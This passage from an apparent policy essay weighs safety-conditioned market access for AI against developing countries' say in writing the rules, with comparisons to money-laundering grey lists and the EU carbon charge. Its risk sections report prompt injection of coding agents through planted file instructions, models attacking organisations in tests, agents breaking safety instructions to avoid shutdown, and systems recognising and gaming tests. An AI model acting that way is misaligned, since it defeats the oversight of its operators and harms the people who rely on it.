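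The network cannot bar anyone from a market, so Kenya's seat gives it a say in evaluation methods but not in trade. But the signatories of the Paris Call want a common framework for evaluating models that draws on the network's work. If market access came to depend on that framework, the institutes' choice of tests would help determine which models a country may import, and most developing countries would have had no part in choosing the tests.

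Incident reports raise a similar problem. High-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to figures from the *World Development Report 2026* that Gill cited before the Barbados summit. If drafters set their priorities by counting reported incidents, they will learn far more about attacks on European banks than about attacks on banks in Malawi. Giving Malawi a vote would not fix this, because its delegate would be voting on evidence from other countries.

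Companies hold even more of the evidence because they know what their models did in training and internal tests, so drafters have good reason to invite them. But Anthropic and OpenAI took part in the Paris meeting, while the published guest list included nobody from India, Brazil or Nigeria. Companies that expect to be regulated had a better chance to comment on the text than most of the governments whose citizens use their products. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, complained in Barbados that power was moving from states "to a small number of companies and persons".

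### What developing countries ask for

The UN held a wider forum, the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This can't be literally true, since the whole General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in March 2024. He presumably meant dedicated talks such as the safety summits, from which many countries have been absent.

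That September, governments made their most direct complaint about who writes the standards. *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dunya News, quotes the Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, at a Security Council session on AI. She said developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and should not simply receive standards they had no adequate part in creating. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, asked who designs the technology, who benefits, who bears the risks and who answers for the harm. Guterres compared AI to climate change and said developing nations should have an equal voice on both.

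Civil society groups made different demands in Geneva. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), which the forum wrote with the Global South Alliance, describes the emerging AI order as illegitimate and neocolonial. The two coalitions want an end to "AI extractivism", their term for an industry that takes minerals, energy, water and cheap labour from the South and leaves the South without power over the result. They also want action against corporate impunity, fairer rules on data, and public investment in computing power that the whole world can use.

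Their remaining main demand, and the most useful one for somebody drafting a safety condition, is that states apply "common but differentiated responsibilities" to AI. Under this principle from environmental law, every country has duties, but those that contributed more to a problem and can afford more must do more about it. Applied to frontier AI, it could mean full duties at once for countries where companies train the largest models, and lighter or later duties for countries whose firms only adapt them.

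None of the five headline demands is for a vote. A club could answer much of Wagner's complaint by giving the Democratic Republic of Congo a full vote, but the coalitions would still object that the same few companies own the data centres. Rich countries could also pay for shared computing power but keep every decision to themselves. A minister negotiating entry to a club would have to decide whether a vote or shared computing power matters more, because founders may well offer one instead of the other.

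Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants to set conditions of her own. She told the summit in Barbados that small states often get no chance to share their view of the rules that affect them. She then agreed that an AI lab should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a switch to cut off a lab's models in an emergency. "It has to be a condition of the sale", she said. This is safety-conditioned market access with the small importer setting the terms. (Barbados is a high-income country in the World Bank's grouping, but its problem is one that many poorer states share.)

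Barbados has a good argument, but it has only about 280,000 people, so a company that dislikes Mottley's terms can stop selling there with little loss. Refusing would cost the company more if the Caribbean states or the African Union imposed the same condition together. A small state therefore has more to gain from joint rules than a large one, provided it helps to write them.

### China's rival organisation

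In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed an alternative forum for writing AI rules, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which his government wanted to base in Shanghai. China presents AI as a matter of the right to development and favours UN-centred governance. Many developing countries find China's offer attractive, according to the Indian Express article. India has stayed out, which the Tribune's commentator attributes to distrust between India and China.

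A government invited to join WAICO should ask whether China can block a decision, who pays for the secretariat, and whether members can rewrite the founding text, because the absence of the United States does not by itself give the Global South control of an organisation. If China drafted the charter and keeps a veto, Kenya would be accepting rules written by others there as well.

But competition from China changes the bargaining. Developers in Asia, Africa and Latin America already build on Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A club without China would have no authority over the companies that make these models, and the Indian Express writer expects such a "Western club" to provoke a parallel Chinese bloc with its own standards. Exporters in Nairobi might then have to satisfy both blocs, but two powers competing for Kenya's membership would each have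 a reason to offer it something, perhaps including a say in writing the conditions. The Tribune's commentator sees the same opening for India and urges it to help define an "incident" and a "capability threshold" before Washington and Beijing settle the definitions without it.

### The case for a small founding group

Defenders of small founding groups argue first that they can act faster, since frontier models can improve a great deal in the time it takes nearly 200 governments to agree on an agenda. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister and joint initiator of the Call for Control, said that the G7 and the G20 have a more focused approach than the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman*. The two groups differ considerably in who would write the conditions, because India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa belong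 to the G20, while no developing country belongs to the G7.

The UN's recent effort shows what worries people who favour a small group. In Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop a common framework for managing AI risk within a year. The closing statement contained no firm funding, and neither Washington nor Beijing had signalled a commitment, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. Gill had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, and its lack of binding force is partly why almost everyone may help to write it.

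However, small groups are not reliably fast. The Indian Express writer describes how the UN made rules for state conduct in cyberspace. A limited group of government experts first met in 2004, took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms, and deadlocked in 2017. The General Assembly later set up a working group open to every member alongside a new expert group, and both reaffirmed the norms in 2021. The writer concludes that consensus-based processes are too slow for AI, which seems right. But the small group was slow too, and it deadlocked over self-defence and the laws of war, so adding or removing thirty small states would probably have made little difference.

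Secrecy is a stronger argument. An evaluator who finds that a model can help somebody make a pathogen should not send the details to every foreign ministry. This justifies restricting some test results, but not drafting the trade rule in private, since a threshold for training compute or a definition of "imported AI product" doesn't help a terrorist. The Paris signatories already make a similar distinction, having agreed to publish the results of non-sensitive evaluations in a common public repository.

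The remaining argument is that a safety regime needs the states where companies build frontier models, but these states may refuse to join a body where others can outvote them. Neither the United States nor China signed the Call for Control, for example, although its organisers tried to accommodate them. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said he would personally prefer something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) within the UN, but left the form open so that nobody would reject it merely for being a UN body, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026).

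This argument supports a small group only if the frontier states join it. Ten rich countries without the United States or China would exclude most of the world and still have no authority over most frontier developers. They could use their markets as leverage, as the EU does, but then they should defend the rule as a condition on their own imports, not as an agreement among frontier states.

A frontier state can also set terms without forming a group. In June 2026 President Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models on national security grounds. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* describes how G7 leaders responded by discussing a scheme to let "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, regain access. France and Japan were asking for an exception to a decision in which they had no vote. Developing countries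 were further removed from the decision because they did not belong to the group discussing the exception. At lunch with the G7 leaders, Altman said that "the citizens of the free world make the rules". Kenyans, Indians and Brazilians also elect their governments, but their countries are not G7 members.

### Seats, votes and later changes

Støre compared his proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is useful because the IAEA gives powerful states a privileged place without excluding the rest. Its Board of Governors has 35 members. Each year the outgoing board designates the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology and the leading country of any region those ten leave out. All member states elect the rest of the board, with seats divided among the regions.

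On an AI board built this way, the United States and China could count on seats, and Africa would have at least one even if no African company trained a frontier model. But that seat would go to the continent's most advanced country, which might not represent the others well. Apartheid South Africa held Africa's designated seat at the IAEA until 1977, when the board gave it to Egypt. Elected seats are a better safeguard for a country such as Malawi, which is unlikely to lead its region in AI but could win its neighbours' votes.

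How members can amend the rules may matter more to late joiners than who sits on the first board. Suppose 15 rich countries found a club and 35 developing countries join later. If two-thirds of the members can amend the rules, a change needs 34 of the 50 votes, so the 35 newcomers could rewrite every threshold without any founder's consent. If amendments need consensus, one founder can block any change.

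Founders will see the danger in the two-thirds rule, and frontier states might refuse to join on those terms. One compromise is a double majority, in which an amendment needs the support of most members and most of the states that host frontier developers. Developing countries could then block changes they disliked and pass their own amendments if they persuaded some of the frontier states. They would still need those states' votes to loosen a rule they had inherited, which is a good reason to make the first rules temporary. If the thresholds lapsed after three years unless members voted to renew them, the founders would have to seek the newcomers' support.

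A promise to share power later can take decades to fulfil if it has no deadline. In 1999 the IAEA's members approved expanding its board to 43 seats, with more room for regions that felt under-represented. The change needed ratification by two-thirds of member states, and 25 years later it had not taken effect.

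## Whose risks the conditions address and who is exposed to them

A club could share votes fairly and still write rules about the wrong dangers. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, argues that international safety work already has this problem, because it increasingly measures one category of risk and overlooks the category behind many of the harms Africans already experience. Liz Orembo works for Research ICT Africa, a research organisation, and serves on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy.

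### Model risks and deployment risks

Orembo separates model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which depend on who uses it and in what society. Her examples of deployment risks are a credit-scoring system that shuts informal workers out of loans, a digital identity programme that citizens can't meaningfully refuse, a welfare system whose decisions can't be appealed, and a medical translation tool that fails in a language nobody tested it in.

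Orembo concludes that a model can pass every frontier safety evaluation and still do harm when used unchanged somewhere else. Suppose lenders in two countries use the same model to score applicants. In the first country, applicants have payslips, and anyone rejected can complain to a regulator that can fine the lender. In the second, the model lowers a street trader's score because she has no payslips, and the regulator has three staff. If the developer publishes a report admitting that the model is unreliable for people without formal jobs, the first regulator can act on it, but the second probably can't. Orembo says that safety frameworks assume, among other things, working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity and a press able to expose failures.

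There is decent evidence that an AI system's results depend on the setting where it is used. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the first from a body of 40 scientists that the General Assembly set up in 2025, describes a system that helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes. It saved thousands from preventable blindness because an existing care network made sure that patients got treatment afterwards; without that network, the software would have done little more than identify who needed treatment.

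Orembo's distinction is less clear than it looks. In her starkest example, which she credits to the UN panel, machines translate antibiotics as insecticides. That is a defect in the model, and the developer could catch it before release by testing in the relevant language. In the credit-scoring example, by contrast, the harm comes from how a lender and a state behave, and the software may be far simpler than a frontier model.

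A condition on market access could require developers to test medical translation in Kiswahili. But a condition that covered credit scoring would have to set rules for Kenya's lending market, which is much more intrusive than anything in the EU's rules for model developers. Critics who want the condition to cover every deployment risk would be asking for this kind of intrusion.

A rule also isn't imperialist just because it leaves some risks out. Kenya's parliament can regulate a lender in Nairobi but has no authority over a laboratory in California, so it makes sense for an international rule to concentrate on the laboratory. Orembo calls the frontier concerns legitimate. Her objection becomes serious when a rule makes Kenya use scarce money and staff on frontier risks while local ones go unattended.

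### What African and Indian officials wrote

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which its Executive Council adopted in Accra in July 2024, is the nearest thing to a common African position. Its list of main risks, which is not ranked by importance, starts with environmental harm, because data centres use a lot of energy and fresh water, and discarded hardware becomes waste. Bias and privacy come next, followed by gender inequality, job losses, unequal access to AI and intellectual property. The last group, "risks to African values", includes disinformation, election manipulation and the misuse of indigenous knowledge. The list does not include engineered pathogens or loss of control over AI.

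A later part of the strategy, on safety and security, comes closer to the frontier agenda. It adds cyberattacks and the dangers of putting generative AI into critical infrastructure and military systems. It also describes a catastrophic risk, that an AI system could wrongly predict a conflict and help to start a war by leading one side to raise its threat posture and the other to respond in kind.

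The African Union took part of its list of safety threats from a British government paper, according to a footnote. This could mean that it adopted foreign fears, but it is just as likely that African officials found the paper useful. The strategy dates from mid-2024, when AI agents, systems that act towards a goal with little supervision, could do much less than they can now, so their absence from the list is weak evidence of what African governments fear today. The African Union also asked for African-led research on short-, medium- and long-term risks, which suggests that it did not regard its list as final.

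India has written more about loss of control. The Government of India's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), written by a committee that the electronics and IT ministry appointed, sort risks into six numbered categories: malicious use, with deepfakes as the leading example; discrimination; lack of transparency; systemic risks such as market concentration; loss of control; and threats to national security. The committee does not say that the numbers are a ranking, so loss of control being fifth is weak evidence that the committee considers it a low priority.

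The committee devotes a separate passage to loss of control. It wants people to be able to review and override AI at critical decision points. Where machines act too fast for human review, as in high-speed trading, it suggests circuit breakers that stop the system automatically. It also warns that advanced systems might develop covert ways of communicating with each other. Indian officials therefore don't seem to consider the whole subject a Western obsession. Still, none of the examples under the six headings involves a pathogen.

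India disagrees with the supporters of safety conditions mostly about method. The committee wants existing regulators to govern how people use AI, and in general "not to regulate the underlying technology itself". It sees no need for a separate AI law at this stage. One of the lead authors told DW that India's approach favours self-regulation and voluntary measures, unlike the EU's. A club that required members to license frontier models by law would therefore ask India to abandon its method, even where the two agree about the danger.

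The committee also wants a risk framework based on evidence of actual harm in India, drawn partly from a national database to which companies could report incidents without fear of penalties. This should work well for deepfakes, which are common, but it cannot work for an engineered pandemic, because the database would contain no evidence of one until it had already begun. By the time governments have the evidence, it may be too late to act on it, a problem the United Nations panel calls the evidence dilemma. The Indian committee seems to see the difficulty, since it also recommends simulation exercises and research into future risks.

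The third text, the declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026, discusses danger least. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published it and listed 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. Most of it concerns access to AI, skills, science and economic growth. The endorsers agree that understanding AI's "potential security aspects remains important" and recognise the value of voluntary measures led by industry. The declaration doesn't mention pathogens, loss of control or any kind of catastrophe.

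This silence does not establish the Global South's position, since the United States, China, Russia and Britain all endorsed the declaration, while South Africa and Nigeria are not on the ministry's list of endorsers. Aletihad (2026) reports that India delayed publication by a day to collect more signatures, and that Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, had told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI". A text that had to satisfy him would not have said much about binding safety rules. Kenya endorsed this declaration in February and the Call for Control, which is mostly about frontier models, in September.

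The gap between these texts and the frontier agenda is therefore small for cyberattacks, which both the African Union and India mention, and widest for engineered pathogens.

### What the UN's scientists found

Defenders of safety conditions reply that a catastrophe would also affect countries that did not list it as a concern, and that poor countries would suffer most. The UN panel gives them some support. Eight of its 40 members are from African countries, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines co-chairs it with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Members serve in a personal capacity and broadly agree with the findings, although none has to endorse every point.

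The panel finds that AI's abilities are improving faster than the methods for managing its risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It says malicious novices may be able to use AI for fraud, cyberattacks and disinformation, and in biotechnology. It also finds that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

It calls the global South "disproportionately vulnerable to AI misuse risks" because local resilience and the capacity to limit damage are weak, but it gives the claim one sentence and one source. The panel itself warns that most evidence on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking places. South Centre (2026), a think tank that developing countries run together, likewise complains that global aggregates hide the detail those countries need. "The global South" covers countries as different as Singapore's neighbours and Malawi, and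 the claim may hold for some dangers but not others, so it helps to trace each danger from its cause to its victims.

### An engineered pathogen

For AI to contribute to a man-made epidemic, somebody first has to get past a model's safeguards or find a model without any. The model then has to supply knowledge the person lacks, perhaps by explaining why an experiment keeps failing. The person still needs materials, equipment and enough practical skill to make the pathogen and release it. Once it is released, nobody can control which countries it reaches.

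The evidence for the early steps is incomplete. No known outbreak has started this way, and a model that answers virology questions very well may still be unable to guide a beginner through months of laboratory work. But the United Nations panel reports that the best models now answer about 95% of the questions on a test of PhD-level science, up from 36% in 2023, and that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their internal risk thresholds. Companies usually have a reason for holding back a product, though outsiders have no standard way to check the thresholds. This evidence is enough to justify precautions, but not enough to estimate how likely the catastrophe is.

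The evidence about what follows a release is much firmer, because it comes from COVID-19. At the end of 2021, a year after the first mass vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with about three in four in high-income countries. A country that cannot make vaccines or outbid richer buyers has to wait for them, and it would probably have to wait again if an engineered virus were released.

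Preparedness scores support the same conclusion but are less reliable. The Global Health Security Index rates countries out of 100 on how well they can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. In its 2019 edition, high-income countries averaged 51.9, against 40.2 for all 195 countries. But that edition ranked the United States first, and more than a million Americans then died of COVID-19. Peru, an upper-middle-income country, recorded the highest death rate. Many of the poorest countries recorded fewer deaths, partly because their people are younger and partly because they undercounted deaths. A pathogen that killed the young would produce a different pattern of deaths, so COVID-19 is a better guide to which countries would get vaccines in a future pandemic than to which would suffer the most deaths.

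Rich governments helped create the queue for vaccines by buying the early doses in bulk, and several of them would be founders of any AI safety club. If they justify the club by the vulnerability of poor countries, a negotiator from Malawi could fairly ask for a promise about vaccines as well. Such a promise would help Malawi in any pandemic, including one unrelated to AI.

### An automated attack on a bank or hospital

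An AI agent attacking a bank would look for a flaw in the bank's software, write code to exploit it, and move through the network until it could transfer money. In a hospital, it might lock patient records and demand a ransom. Criminals already do all of this, but an agent lets them do it faster and against many targets at once, including some too small to have been worth a skilled person's time.

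The cyberattack hazard is better established than the biological one. The UN panel says that criminals have already used AI to assist in cyberattacks. It also cites tests in which attackers planted hidden instructions in the files that AI coding agents were reading. As many as 84% of these attempts got the agent to run a harmful command. An organisation can therefore be attacked through its own AI assistant. OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted that their models attacked other organisations during tests, with no criminal involved.

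These attacks cross borders easily because banks in Frankfurt and Lilongwe may run the same software with the same flaw. The bank in Lilongwe is likely to take longer to repair it and to have fewer specialists to call, because low-income countries have almost none of the world's computer security incident response teams.

Attackers have already exploited such weakness without AI. In 2016 thieves sent forged payment orders in the name of Bangladesh's central bank and stole $81 million from its account in New York. In 2022 criminals crippled Costa Rica's finance ministry, and the country's president declared a national emergency. A second attack forced the public health service to shut down its systems.

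But some poor countries' governments have acted on cybersecurity. The International Telecommunication Union's 2024 cybersecurity index puts Rwanda, Kenya, Tanzania, Bangladesh and India in its top group of 46 countries, although it measures commitments such as laws, agencies and training, so a high score doesn't prove that a particular hospital in Kigali has updated its computers. And criminals who want money have good reason to prefer rich victims. The claim that poor countries are more vulnerable is therefore more convincing as a claim about recovery than about who gets attacked, because a hospital without backups or specialists will stay closed for longer.

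The panel also finds that models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little training text, and that safeguards may not fit the way people use technology locally. Its example is an AI-powered scam in East Africa that targets mobile money accounts in a local language. The scam involves both of Orembo's kinds of risk, because it exploits a fault in the model and the way Kenyans pay for things.

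### Losing control of AI agents

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues something its operators did not want and they cannot reliably stop it. Even without being hostile, an agent with a badly specified task, broad access and no working off switch could do a lot of damage.

The United Nations panel says that agents already violate instructions in some cases, and that AI systems in laboratory tests have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising tests, and can produce misleading results. The length of some software tasks that agents can complete has doubled every four to seven months, so operators have more reason to leave them unsupervised. This evidence does not prove that a catastrophe is coming, and a laboratory can set up an artificial situation in which disobedience is easy to provoke. But the OpenAI and Anthropic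 incidents make it harder to dismiss the evidence as a product of laboratory conditions.

It is much less clear who would suffer. An escaped agent would most likely do its damage through computer networks. A poor country would have the same weaknesses it has against any cyberattack, and it would also have little influence over the foreign company that runs the agent. Mia Mottley's demand for a switch that would let Barbados cut off a laboratory's models addresses this lack of influence. But a country where farms, clinics and tax offices still work on paper has fewer systems for an agent to disrupt. Kenya may be more exposed than many richer countries in one respect, because so much of its everyday commerce runs through a single mobile money service, M-Pesa.

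The worst outcome some researchers fear is that humans permanently lose control of AI. National income would protect nobody from this. That shared exposure would be a strong reason to prevent it, but it would not support the argument that a safety club mainly helps the poor.

### Whether the condition would reduce the harm

Defenders of safety conditions often conflate three claims: that the harm crosses borders, that poor states are more vulnerable to it, and that the particular condition would reduce it. All three dangers do cross borders. Poor states' greater vulnerability is well supported for access to vaccines and recovery from cyberattacks, but doubtful for loss of control. Neither claim is evidence that the condition would reduce the harm.

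A country's greater vulnerability to a risk makes a safety rule more valuable to it only if the rule reduces that risk. Suppose that an engineered pandemic would kill one person in 1,000 in Germany and three in 1,000 in Malawi. A rule that halved the chance of the pandemic would benefit the average Malawian three times as much as the average German, but a rule that left the chance unchanged would benefit neither.

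The EU's duties on developers are a fairly direct way to reduce the danger, because they require the companies behind the largest models to find and reduce the risks. Brussels wrote these duties with Europeans in mind. But if a company makes a model safer in order to sell it in Germany, and offers the same version elsewhere, people in Malawi benefit too, even though Malawi has signed nothing. If the safer model prevents a pandemic, for example, countries outside the agreement can't be excluded from that protection.

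Malawi's vulnerability is therefore a good argument for rules on frontier developers, but pressing Malawi to join a club needs a separate justification.

Under the import ban that Trager and colleagues propose, Germany could refuse the Nairobi firm's email assistant because Kenya has no certificate. The American model underneath would be just as dangerous as before, and anyone who wanted to misuse it still could. Trager and colleagues would answer that the ban works indirectly, by giving Kenya a reason to adopt proper oversight so that reckless developers can't escape regulation by moving there.

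The strength of this answer depends on where developers could plausibly go. According to the United Nations panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and all other countries had 10%. A laboratory that wanted to train a frontier model could not simply move to Nairobi. The answer is much stronger for countries that are building very large data centres, and a rule could apply only to them. Kenya would then be exempt until it started building such data centres.

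Adapting a model needs much less computing power than training one and can happen almost anywhere. Somebody in an uncertified country could download an open-weight model and strip out its safeguards. An import ban on AI products is a poor way to deal with this danger, because a person planning an attack does not need to sell the modified model in Germany or any other market. The panel rates a developer's ability to prevent misuse of an open-weight model after release as "almost none". Any useful check therefore has to come before release, in the country where the developer works, so a club without China could not check Chinese models.

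Even when a condition applies to the right company, its value depends on the quality of the safety tests. According to the panel, companies largely design their own tests, and government experts mostly see the data that developers choose to share. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested. A certificate could therefore give Kenyan officials unwarranted confidence. Still, a test that finds half of the dangerous faults is much better than none, and a duty to report incidents can reveal some of the faults the test missed. But a government that claims its condition will prevent a catastrophe should be able to say which faults the tests can find and what the developer must do about them.

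Export conditions can even increase the harm. The panel says that defending against AI-assisted attacks will depend partly on defenders adopting AI themselves, especially for critical infrastructure, because defenders can use the same models to find the flaws that attackers look for. If the United States denied Kenya its best models because Kenya lacked a certificate, Kenyan banks might have to use older tools against new attackers. The denial would keep the models from some criminals in Kenya, but criminals can also operate from certified countries. An exporting government could reduce the damage by exempting defensive uses or giving trusted institutions supervised access.

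The reply to Orembo is therefore partly right. Poor countries do have a stake in frontier safety, and for some dangers their stake is probably larger than Germany's. That supports strict duties on the companies that build the models, but it gives much less support to trade barriers against countries whose firms only adapt them.

### One testing programme or two

Orembo's objection would still have force if frontier safety work took up the few people and little money a developing country has for AI oversight. The panel says that even in rich countries, most governments lack the technical staff to understand rapid technological change and adapt their rules to it. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. If Kenya could hire ten good evaluators and a club required six of them to study biological risk, only four would remain to test whether a health chatbot works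 in Luo.

The two kinds of work overlap because both need people who can test a model systematically, computers to run it on, and the developer's permission to examine more than the public version. Both also benefit from a shared record of what went wrong. India's proposed incident database would take reports of discrimination as well as of attacks on infrastructure, and the African Union wants a centre of excellence to study AI threats to both democratic institutions and critical infrastructure.

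Language testing is the best candidate for a shared programme. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but grants it in Zulu, a person in Stockholm can use a translation program to make the request in Zulu and read the answer. Rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to want good safeguards in African languages. The same testers can also check whether the model confuses medicines or fails to recognise a local scam. The AI safety institutes' joint exercise in ten languages, including Kiswahili, was a modest start. Fortune (2026) reported that companies at the New Delhi summit also voluntarily promised to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and contexts.

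Other work is harder to share. Judging whether a model's advice would help somebody make a pathogen requires specialists in biology and secure handling of the results. Finding out whether a lender's software rejects market traders requires access to the lender's records, interviews with the traders and perhaps a court order. The two tasks need different experts. South Africa and India have enough scientists to attempt both, but Malawi would have to choose between them.

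Whether the lists compete therefore depends largely on what a condition requires a government to do itself. If every certified country must be able to test for biological risk, the poorest will have to neglect their own priorities to qualify. If they may rely on tests run by another institute, or by several that pool their staff, they can keep their own people for the harms that only they are likely to notice. The condition could also put more of the work on developers, who have the staff and the money. A company that wants to sell a model in Kenya and Germany could be required to show that its safeguards work in Kiswahili as well as German, and Kenya's ten evaluators could then spend their time checking the company's results.

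## What it costs to comply or stay out, and whether joining is a free choice

Whether a state can refuse a safety condition depends on the costs of refusing and complying. Nobody has measured either cost for AI, because no AI safety club has operated. But other regimes already put similar pressure on countries outside them, and economists have studied the effects on those countries.

### The money-laundering grey list

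The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created, keeps two lists of countries with weak money-laundering controls: a blacklist of those that are not cooperating, and a grey list of those that have promised to fix the weaknesses and are under closer watch until they do. In February 2021 the grey list had nineteen entries, including Ghana, Pakistan, Senegal and Uganda, and no G7 member.

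Grey-listing does not prohibit banks from sending money to a country. But once FATF puts Ghana on the list, a London bank's compliance software rates the country as riskier, and its staff have to check each payment to Accra more closely. Some banks decide the business is no longer worth the trouble and stop serving the local banks that rely on them for access to dollars.

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper, estimated the damage using quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 mostly emerging and developing economies, 28 of which had been on the list. FATF lists countries with weak institutions, which deter investors even without a listing. To separate the two effects, Kida and Paetzold used a statistical procedure that searched 2,842 candidate variables, built from data such as credit ratings and American interest rates, and controlled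 for those that predicted either capital inflows or listing. They found that listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP (95% confidence interval: 4.6% to 10.5%). The estimate fell to 4.8% when they looked only at the quarters closest to the announcement.

These figures are shares of quarterly GDP, and listing episodes make up only about 0.7% of the data. Several earlier studies had found little or no effect, but one by Collin, Cook and Soramaki in 2016 counted payment messages between banks and found 7–10% fewer payments going into listed countries.

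A newer study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), finds a smaller effect. It covered 86 countries, 45 of them listed at some point, and also measured the sudden change in flows when FATF published its decision. It estimates that capital inflows fell by about 2.3% of quarterly GDP, less than a third of the IMF paper's figure. The estimated combined annual effect, including money that leaves the country, is about 1% of GDP. Emerging and developing economies lost roughly twice as much as advanced ones, and countries that got off the list recovered only 40–70% of their losses.

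The fall in capital inflows overstates the loss of income, since much of the money is loans that the country would have had to repay. Some of the money may also have moved to informal channels that the data miss. Lagarda and Verastegui say they did not test whether listing reduces money laundering, so their study estimates the cost of listing but not any benefit.

An AI club could have two of these effects. First, failing an audit could hurt a country even without a ban. If Kenya failed one, a German hotel chain might drop its Kenyan software supplier even if German law still allowed the purchase. Second, a country that regained its certificate might not regain its customers for some time. But the effects of an import ban on AI products would probably be smaller, because almost every business needs a bank, whereas few firms in developing countries export AI. A ban on exporting chips and models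 to an uncertified country would be more comparable, and would do more harm as the country's economy came to depend on AI.

### The carbon border charge

Since January 2026 the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) has put a charge on the carbon dioxide that foreign producers release in making the iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity they sell to the EU. European factories pay for their own emissions, and the EU introduced the charge so that imports would not undercut them. European importers will pay it by buying certificates, starting in February 2027 for goods shipped in 2026.

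Singh and Agarwal (2026), in *How the European Union’s carbon tax works*, report that making a tonne of Indian steel releases 2.54 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with a world average of 1.9, and that a certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide cost a little over €75 in the first half of 2026. At that price, the full charge on a tonne of Indian steel would be about €190. The actual charge starts lower and rises as the EU withdraws the free permits it still gives its own mills.

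For Africa, the main study is the African Climate Foundation and LSE's *Implications for African Countries of a Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2023), which ran two economic models with carbon priced at €87 a tonne. In one, no African country lost more than 0.18% of its GDP. In the other, the continent lost 0.91%, or $25 billion. African exports to the EU fell by up to 13.9% for aluminium and 8.2% for iron and steel, though a fair share of the goods went to China and India instead.

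The two results differ by a factor of five or more, and the larger one gets the attention. *The EU's landmark carbon tool presents major catch-22 for Africa*, published in African Arguments, reports the study team's figure of $25 billion. The European Commission expects African countries to lose at most $2.3 billion a year in exports, according to Nanyang Technological University (2026). The Commission has an interest in a low number, and lost exports differ from lost GDP. Still, a $2.3 billion export loss would need very large knock-on effects to cause a $25 billion loss of income, so the smaller result looks more plausible for the charge in its present form.

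The estimated losses depend more on which imports the charge covers than on which economic model is used. When the African Climate Foundation and LSE team modelled a charge on every import, eleven of Africa's least developed countries lost more than 1.5% of GDP, and the worst affected lost 8.4%. The AI import ban could likewise do more damage if it is read broadly, because even a rose grower's scheduling software could then count.

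Some of the cost comes from paperwork. A producer that can't document its emissions may have to pay based on a default figure, which can be higher than its actual emissions. The African Climate Foundation and LSE's *Trade and Climate Sustainability 2026 Series* (2026) therefore treats the capacity to measure and verify emissions as a critical near-term priority. An AI firm with a safe product would have the same trouble if there were no accredited tester nearby.

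Exporters can also comply without changing much. The climate think tank Sandbag (2025) describes "resource shuffling", in which a company sends its cleanest goods to Europe and sells the dirtier ones at home. African aluminium exporters could make an extra €118 million this way, with no benefit to the climate. An AI developer could similarly sell a model with strong safeguards in Germany and a cheaper one with weaker safeguards in Ghana.

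The charge would cut global emissions by only 0.1–0.16%, according to a UN trade and development study that African Arguments cites. AI conditions might achieve more, since a few companies build the frontier models while carbon comes from everywhere. But the estimate illustrates how a rule with a worthy goal can impose real costs abroad and barely advance that goal.

The biggest difference from an AI club is that a steelmaker can pay the charge and keep selling. It can also reduce the charge by cutting its own emissions, whatever its government does. A firm in Nairobi would have neither option under a ban on products from uncertified countries.

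### India's objections

In May 2025, India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called the carbon charge a "repeat of colonialism", according to EUobserver's *EU trade deal at risk without exemption from carbon tax, India warns* (2025). She said developing countries should be left to go green by themselves.

India's government relies mainly on the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which civil society groups want to extend to AI. The commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, says India has about 17% of the world's people and 3–3.5% of its carbon emissions (Business Today's *'Some economy will have to go down...'* (2025)). In October 2026 he added that rich countries had not kept their promises to provide climate finance and technology (Business Today's *'EU shooting itself in the foot'*).

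India also objects to the method. Its own carbon trading scheme limits emissions per unit of output, which India considers better suited to a growing economy than a cap on total emissions. India has accused the EU of breaking the World Trade Organization's rule against discrimination, though it had filed no formal case by May 2025. In August 2026 the environment ministers of the BRICS countries, a group that includes India, China, Brazil and South Africa, called carbon border charges like the EU's "unilateral, punitive, discriminatory and protectionist" (Business Standard's *Brics nations oppose EU's CBAM, say it burdens developing economies* (2026)). The group's leaders repeated the phrase in September.

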